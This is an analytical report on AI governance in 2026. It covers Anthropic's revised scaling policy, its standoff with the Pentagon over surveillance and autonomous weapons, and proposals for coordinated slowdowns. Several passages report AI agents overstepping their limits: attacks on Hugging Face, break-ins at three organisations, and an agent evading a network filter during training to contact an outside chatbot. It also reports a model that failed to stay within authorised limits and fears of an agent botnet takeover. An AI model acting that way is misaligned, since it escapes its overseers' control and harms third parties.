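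Many people overlooked the footnote, and some Anthropic staff encouraged them to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

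Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and Anthropic (2026) judged the cost reasonable. But that month it also narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued, without citing competitors as a reason, that a dangerous model was more likely to reach many people through a trick that defeated its filters than through theft.

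### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
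| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument, covering well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage important work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not do this |
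| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and test how its models behave | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves |

For the most capable models, the industry recommendations also call for security at roughly Level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. This would protect model weights from theft by governments. Anthropic previously expected to need that level of security when its models became capable enough, but now promises only to work towards it.

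Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

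The promise does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were level, and Anthropic and Google had excellent safeguards but OpenAI's were poor, Anthropic would have no obligation to wait. If the other laboratories adopted the same rule, one careless laboratory would be enough to release all the rest. Even without a careless laboratory, the promise takes effect only when Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals' precautions, and companies keep many of those secret.

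Anthropic has since softened this a little. In April 2026 it revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to clarify that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. The version in force by July adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the two promises don't cover. That is a statement of intent, and nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

### What Anthropic added

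Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals and target dates. The goals are not binding, but the company publicly grades its progress on them. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways past its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). So a goal without penalties can lead to real work. But Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could reach and judged for itself whether it had.

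Every three to six months, the company must also publish a Risk Report that covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. If it wants to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe in the report how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve such a report. Under the old footnote, the board had to approve the change to the policy but only had to consult the trust, so the trust has gained a veto.

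Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review at any time and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). If the trustees request reviews, they will depend less on what executives tell them about a model.

### The company's reasons and its author's reasons

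Anthropic's main reason is that stopping alone would let less careful rivals set the pace, which is the reason developers usually give for racing. It had hoped that if a model crossed a threshold, this would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but they didn't, partly because the test results were unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are already available.

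Anthropic also said the US government had lost interest in regulating AI, and one company may be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models would need. RAND describes its highest security level, Level 5, as "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for the change for about a year, gives a somewhat different explanation. He says he mainly wanted to correct a badly designed policy, and that neither a new danger nor a new realisation about regulation prompted the change. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, but he never wanted them to make a careful company stop while others carried on. He thinks binding promises about a fast-changing technology often turn out to require the wrong thing.

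Karnofsky also thought the old policy was making Anthropic less honest with itself. Its leaders thought their models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security ready by then without something close to a pause, perhaps lasting years. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model was below the threshold. He doesn't think they reached any unreasonable conclusions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

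### Did competition force the change?

Anthropic closed a large funding round in the same month, which gives some support to the idea that investors drove the change. But Karnofsky had begun pushing for it in February 2025, a year before that round, and critics mostly blame competition and Anthropic's own leaders, not any particular investor. Investors had an obvious interest in a company that would not stop for years, and leaders can anticipate what investors want without being asked, but there is no sign that removing an investor would have kept the promise in place.

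Anthropic's own account weakens the argument that competition forced it to drop its old promise. After describing how a careful developer might fall behind, Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". No rival had made the promise impractical to keep by February 2026. Anthropic expected one to do so, which may well be a sensible prediction, but it gave up the promise before facing that pressure.

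The old policy also already allowed for a reckless rival, in a footnote. thezvi points out that the footnote applied only if a rival reached a dangerous threshold first, or was about to. If competition had been the only problem, Anthropic could have waited and used the footnote. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to cross the threshold in a close race, even if this adds a lot to the danger. A company that only wants to keep up with its rivals doesn't need nearly that much freedom.

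*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance institute GovAI, offers the best defence of changing the policy early. They think a company that planned to use the footnote would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk, even when this was untrue. Of the realistic options, they prefer that Anthropic admit it would not stop alone, explain why, and publish more about the risks. Their first reaction was "rather negative", but they became more positive after studying the details. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

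Williams and Freund also list promises that Anthropic could easily have made, such as spending a minimum amount on its safety goals or requiring a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. Competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left these out. A board can vote in an afternoon, for example, which is too little time for a rival to overtake the company.

Anthropic has promised to match its rivals' restraint in one situation, and Karnofsky accepts that slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. Competition therefore seems to explain fairly well why Anthropic doesn't want to pause alone. It explains much less well why Anthropic replaced a rule with its own judgement. That seems to have been a choice, because Karnofsky would object to rigid rules even if Anthropic's rivals were careful.

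### The price of a withdrawn promise

thezvi agrees that it was better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly on the day it mattered. Habryka thinks the old policy was so unworkable that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both still want to hold the company responsible, because people made decisions on the strength of the promise. Some took jobs at Anthropic, or defended it to others, because they believed it would stop.

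Anthropic had retreated before. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom thezvi quotes, recalls that in 2022 Anthropic employees eased his worries by telling him the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. After Anthropic abandoned that position, they pointed to the RSP instead. Repeated retreats can leave outsiders with no reason to rely on a company's next promise, even if each retreat was justified. The damage extends beyond Anthropic, because agreements between laboratories also depend on each believing the others.

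Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026. That is a fair excuse for having made the promise, but also a reason for caution about the new conditional promises, which depend on Anthropic judging its rivals correctly.

### What the other companies changed

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had updated its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to allow it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

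This clause resembles the footnote that Anthropic gave up. A rival has to act first, and OpenAI has to announce its response. In a close race, the clause is arguably stricter than Anthropic's new policy, although OpenAI judges whether the conditions are met. Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in February 2025, when it said its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

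The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems came close to specified dangers, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts".

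Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, relying mostly on published material and partly on a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta came fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Those three and Alibaba did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their scores. Mistral replied that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls.

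The institute chose several reviewers who were already very worried about advanced AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so other experts might have given higher grades. The finding that four companies weakened their commitments depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare an old safety framework with a new one. Those four companies also took the top four places in the ranking, probably because a company can only weaken commitments it has already made.

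Four companies may have moved in the same direction within about a year and a half because they faced the same pressure, but they may also have copied one another, or each found its first policy impractical. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives". But he also says that the race, which the companies now give as their reason for changing their policies, is their own fault because they resisted attempts to turn their voluntary promises into law.

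### The halts of 2026

If competition made it impossible to stop, no leading developer should have stopped voluntarily in 2026. Two of them did so repeatedly.

| Company and month | What it halted | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
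| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Most other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent evaded a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | Shelved |
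| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, to January |

The costs are hard to find in the companies' sales. OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the third quarter despite its August halt, and both companies were raising money in November. Neither company lost its customers or its investors by stopping for a few weeks, though delays to training may cost more later, when a new model arrives late.

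These halts still don't show that a company can afford to stop alone. OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with break-ins in August, so each slowed down while a main rival was doing the same. Most of the halts also followed an accident. A company that carried on after a public break-in would risk lawsuits, investigations and the loss of nervous customers, so stopping may have made commercial sense. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company found the problem in its own tests before the public could use the model. But a model that exceeds its instructions could also harm paying customers and give them reason to leave.

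The November delay is the most informative, because no incident prompted it. Amodei said Anthropic wanted more time to improve its security safeguards and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to help develop the next.

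Delaying was easier for Anthropic by then, because its stock market listing had just raised far more money than it needed for the coming year and OpenAI had shelved its next model. The six-week delay was also short compared with the years of delay that cooperation produces in Gan's model. In April, thezvi promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. Six weeks probably doesn't meet those conditions, but a second extension in January might.

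### When the company is the main witness

Outsiders know about most of these decisions only through the companies that made them. In a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The examples he has given include the delay of its Mythos model and very strict filters on biology. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. A company can therefore be forced into caution as well as carelessness, and its explanation may not mention that it was forced.

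Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that no rival had yet forced it to act, and Karnofsky could have blamed competition alone when he explained the new policy. Because these admissions weaken the more flattering explanation, they are better evidence than a general claim to have put safety first. Amodei's latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also weakens the idea that developers are helpless. He writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

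Outside reviewers can check facts more easily than motives. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, questioned the method behind a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. A reviewer can test whether a safeguard works, but the result won't reveal whether executives delayed a model out of conscience or fear of a lawsuit. The private messages and sworn testimony in the OpenAI case gave much better evidence of motives, but they emerged only because Musk sued.

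A company's reasons are easier to test against conditions it has set in advance. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a "significant lead" and can't show that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it goes ahead anyway under those conditions, it will not be able to blame its rivals. But Anthropic also decides what counts as a significant lead, and it could later choose a definition that it doesn't meet. To prevent this, it could publish now how many months ahead it would have to be and let a reviewer approved by the trust measure the lead.

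## Can an AI company refuse a government that is also its customer?

Two days after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it refused to give up two limits on how the US military could use Claude. The government was a customer, but it also had powers that ordinary customers lack. For example, it could forbid its contractors to use a supplier's products in their government work.

### The two excluded uses

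The US military began using Claude in 2024. In January 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to the radio station WFMD. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explained why in February.

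Amodei thought surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Government agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Permitting every lawful use would therefore permit surveillance he considered wrong.

His objection to autonomous weapons might not be permanent. He wrote that they could prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them. He offered to help the department make them more reliable, but it did not accept. Anthropic did not object to the military's other uses of Claude, which included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

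### What the department threatened

TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic says it won’t give US military unconditional AI use* (2026) reported that the department gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree. The department threatened to remove Claude from its systems and designate the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force Anthropic to drop its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. They make more sense as pressure on Anthropic than as judgements about Claude.

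Anthropic still refused. That Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026). Taken literally, his ban could have ruined the company, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it with computing power and also sell to the military.

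Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) replied that a designation could stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but that Hegseth had no authority to extend it to their work for anyone else. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the department's formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, had the same narrow scope.

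A designation can lead contractors to drop a company's products even where the law doesn't require it. A contractor that uses Claude throughout its business may find it simpler to drop the model than to prove that it kept Claude out of military work. The journalist Barbara Booth reported that defence contractors were dropping Claude within about a week of Hegseth's announcement.

### What OpenAI agreed to

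OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the same Friday. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The red lines include both of Anthropic's exceptions, but the contract clauses OpenAI published are less absolute.

| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI's published terms provide |
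|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | "All lawful purposes", with the limits below |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
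| Enforcement | Contract terms and restrictions built into Claude | Contract terms, cloud-only access, filters that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

The clause on weapons depends partly on the department's own policy, so it would not forbid a weapon that acts without human control if that policy allowed it. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the department cannot loosen the limits by changing its rules. But the published clauses cite a dated version only for the directive on autonomous weapons.

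OpenAI relies more on engineering. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and the department can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud. Cloud-only access is an obstacle for a drone that loses its signal, but it may not be for a weapon with a dependable data link.

The surveillance clause, which OpenAI and the department added on 2 March, comes closer to what Anthropic wanted. It covers commercially purchased personal data, Amodei's main example. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" leaves room to argue that the clause only restates existing law. But the department had still accepted a written limit from OpenAI the day before Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk. It apparently objected less to having limits than to Anthropic's wording or to Anthropic itself.

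### Why a willing rival weakened the refusal

In early March, Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Resource dependence theory would predict that this gave Anthropic considerable power, because the Pentagon used Claude heavily and could not replace it quickly.

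Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company opposed but could not stop the military from buying another model. The department only had to manage until a replacement was ready. It already had agreements with xAI and with Google, which had removed its pledge against weapons work a year earlier, and its agreement with OpenAI now covered classified systems. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September.

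OpenAI says it wanted to calm the dispute. It asked the department to offer every laboratory the same terms, and it opposed Anthropic's designation. Its agreement still made the designation easier for the department. If OpenAI had insisted on Anthropic's wording, officials would have had more reason to compromise.

Anthropic's refusal may also have helped OpenAI obtain the March clause. The dispute had drawn public attention to surveillance using purchased data, and a second company that accepted a deal without limits on it would have faced awkward questions from staff and customers. Neither company has shown that this is why the department agreed to the clause.

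### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government's case begins with accountability, since voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's founders or trustees. In a brief supporting the government, summarised in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It added that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

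In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and weapons "that operate without human involvement". The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who would judge borderline cases, such as when a large purchase of location data becomes mass surveillance. Officials did not want a supplier to make that decision.

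In November the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). "Well, who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two exceptions that Amodei set out in February. If Michael is right, Claude would be of little use to many defence contractors, and the department would have a better practical reason to exclude it.

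Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and that the department may choose its contractors. A supplier that says in advance what it won't sell does not overrule elected officials if they can buy the product elsewhere, as these officials could. Accountability is therefore a much better argument for replacing Anthropic than for punishing it. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic had tried to switch Claude off during an operation. Congress, which is also elected, could settle the surveillance question by banning or expressly allowing the purchases that worried Amodei.

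### Two courts, two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against the government in August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the record justifying the government's actions "slim" and found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, in violation of its right to free speech.

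In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI purchases during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

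On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

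The majority required little evidence that Anthropic would interfere with the military's version of Claude. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). For the judges, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

That reasoning could apply to other developers, including OpenAI, which runs and updates filters on the models it supplies. The department accepted those filters in February, but a later defence secretary might call them a risk. A presidential memo in June also barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. Depending on how officials apply it, the memo could make it harder for OpenAI to tighten a filter or end the contract to enforce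 its red lines.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a fairly small sample.

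The two sides have not settled. In early March Amodei described recent talks as productive, apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post, and offered to supply Claude at nominal cost while the department switched to other models. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war. But on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

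### What the refusal cost

Anthropic lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million. Even if the department had spent the whole sum within a year, it would have been about 1.4 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was about $14 billion in February. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., also abandoned a planned investment of several hundred million dollars.

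The indirect losses may be much larger. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business and damaged its reputation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company has an interest in a high figure while it is suing the government. Still, a bank or an engineering firm with some military work might plausibly hesitate to sign a large contract with a blacklisted supplier.

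Anthropic gained some popularity with the public, and on 28 February Claude overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US rankings. Annualised revenue approached $20 billion by early March and later reached $47 billion, according to Particle News' *Anthropic Files Confidential S-1 as It Eyes a Possible IPO*. But Booth's report describes the coding assistant Claude Code as one of the company's fastest-growing products, and demand for it probably explains far more of the growth than admiration for Anthropic's principles. The revenue shows that Anthropic could afford to refuse, but it doesn't show that refusing made it more money. No published figures show whether refusing helped the company hire or keep staff.

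### Why the pressure failed

The department used its position as a customer, and then the government's legal powers, to try to change a decision that Anthropic's leaders thought their mission required. This attempt at capture failed because Anthropic kept both limits. The department could fairly say that it cancelled the contract to choose a supplier that met its needs, but Hegseth also tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

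Anthropic could refuse because almost all its revenue came from outside the department, it had raised $30 billion that month, and it could pay for two lawsuits. A start-up with equally determined founders that lived on defence contracts might have had to choose between giving in and closing.

Anthropic's supply of computing power was more vulnerable than its revenue. If Hegseth's announcement had taken effect as written, Amazon and Google would have had to choose between Anthropic and the US military. The supply-chain laws did not authorise anything that broad, and Anthropic could ask a judge to enforce their limits. It survived partly because of those laws, which it could not have put in place itself.

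The government also has powers over Anthropic that do not depend on being its customer. In June it ordered the company to suspend two models, and Indian developers lost access to them overnight, according to Constantin. If officials used such orders to win a contract dispute, a company would find the pressure much harder to resist than a cancelled sale.

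## Can rival developers agree to slow down together?

Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying its rivals' models. A developer that wants AI to advance more slowly has a similar problem, because its restraint does not bind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 industry leaders increasingly thought progress might soon have to slow, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone, so they would have to agree to do it together.

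### What an agreement has to provide

An agreement to slow down needs a rule for when developers should do so. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, suggest linking it to tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some research, and the other developers hear about the failure and pause too. Members also need a way to check on one another, and a developer that cheats must lose more than it gains. The agreement must cover every developer that could overtake the others while they pause.

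A conditional commitment, which binds a developer only if named rivals accept the same restraint, removes the penalty for moving first. Take the two distrustful labs from the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma. Each faced a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if both hurried, 12.5 per cent if both were careful, and 18.5 per cent if it was careful alone. Suppose one lab is choosing what to promise and doesn't know whether its rival will make a conditional promise:

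| | Rival promises conditionally | Rival refuses and hurries |
|---|---|---|
| This lab promises unconditionally | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| This lab promises conditionally | 12.5% | 15% |
| This lab refuses and hurries | 15% | 15% |

The lab loses nothing by promising conditionally. If the rival refuses, both hurry, as they would have done anyway.

Once both have promised, though, either lab could hurry in secret and cut the risk it sees from 12.5 to 11 per cent. If its rival finds out in time, the rival hurries too, and the risk rises to 15 per cent. With these figures, cheating no longer lowers a lab's expected risk once the chance of early discovery is above 37.5 per cent. Inspectors can therefore miss a lot of cheating and still keep both labs honest, as long as they catch enough of it while the other lab can still respond.

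Conditional promises work badly if a third capable developer stays out. If the two labs' promises depend on the third lab joining, its refusal releases them both. If they slow down without it, they can gain only as much time as their initial lead. If they are nine months ahead and slow to half speed, they make nine months' progress in 18 months, and by then the third lab has caught up. If they stop completely, it catches up in nine months. Either way, they gain nine months for safety work, provided that the third lab's speed doesn't change.

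### Promises from before the race

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a careful project that shares its values, and to start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The charter suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the details to an agreement with each project.

The clause requires nothing in return, so it is more generous than a conditional commitment. Its main weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold. OpenAI's leaders would have to conclude that a rival was both ahead and careful enough to deserve help, which is hard for people who believe their own lab is the safest. The charter names no outside judge and gives the rival no obvious way to enforce the promise.

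OpenAI has not withdrawn the clause and must still publish the charter. But events in September 2026 suggest the clause has little influence. Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominated the frontier. When Anthropic's chief executive called for everyone to slow down, Altman agreed but did not offer to stop competing. OpenAI could reasonably answer that neither company was clearly ahead.

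*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to make winning the AI race less attractive. AI companies would commit in advance to donate a large part of any profits that amount to a substantial share of the world's output. To use invented figures, a company that had to donate half of its annual profit above $1 trillion would keep $2 trillion if it made $3 trillion. The promise has a low expected cost because few companies expect to earn that much.

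In Gan's model, competition for the prize explained about 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing, so a smaller prize ought to help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* found that companies would benefit from joining such a clause in a wide range of scenarios, and would join more often when the race was more dangerous. But a company that keeps $2 trillion still has a strong reason to race, and one that wants to win for the sake of safety or influence may not care about the money. OpenAI's profit caps were a similar promise about distant profits, and OpenAI dropped them after investors objected.

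Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when developers would cooperate on safety in the first place. They expect cooperation to be more likely when:

- developers trust one another to cooperate;
- everyone gains a lot if all of them do;
- a developer that cooperates alone loses little;
- a developer that exploits the others' caution gains little;
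- everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

If p is the chance that a rival will be careful, being careful is the better choice when

p × the gain from matching a careful rival > (1 − p) × the loss from being careful alone.

In the stag hunt between the two labs, this gave the 58 per cent threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains nothing by matching a careful rival, so even complete trust is not enough. The labs then have to change the payoffs, for example by penalising cheats. Askell and her co-authors recommend joint research, outside oversight, rewards for good conduct and correcting false beliefs about rivals. Most of these measures would work better on developers that are already fairly willing to cooperate than on one determined to win.

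### A letter from the staff

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how AI was speeding up its own development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the report as a call for the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* says Anthropic's pledge applied only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The criticism is fair because nobody has turned the conditional promise into an agreement, so any one competitor can free the others from slowing down by not slowing down itself.

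On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total soon passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

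thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that the letter asks for mechanisms to use later, not for a slowdown now. That made it easy to sign, since nobody had to change a single plan. It was also a sensible order in which to do things, because developers can't rely on an agreement that they have no means of checking.

The US government had already shown that it could hold back individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But these decisions did not give the companies a common rule.

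### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

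In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the extra time would be useful, as Gan's case for slowing down requires.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each company admits outside evaluators, with access like that of an employee.
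2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

For the second step, companies could limit the computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI. The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

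Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this step lets others watch the company without slowing it down, and that any real slowdown depended on other people. The objection was accurate in September but is less so now that Anthropic has delayed training its next model.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly endorsed the essay, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not stop a model from escaping during testing or helping to build its successor inside the company.

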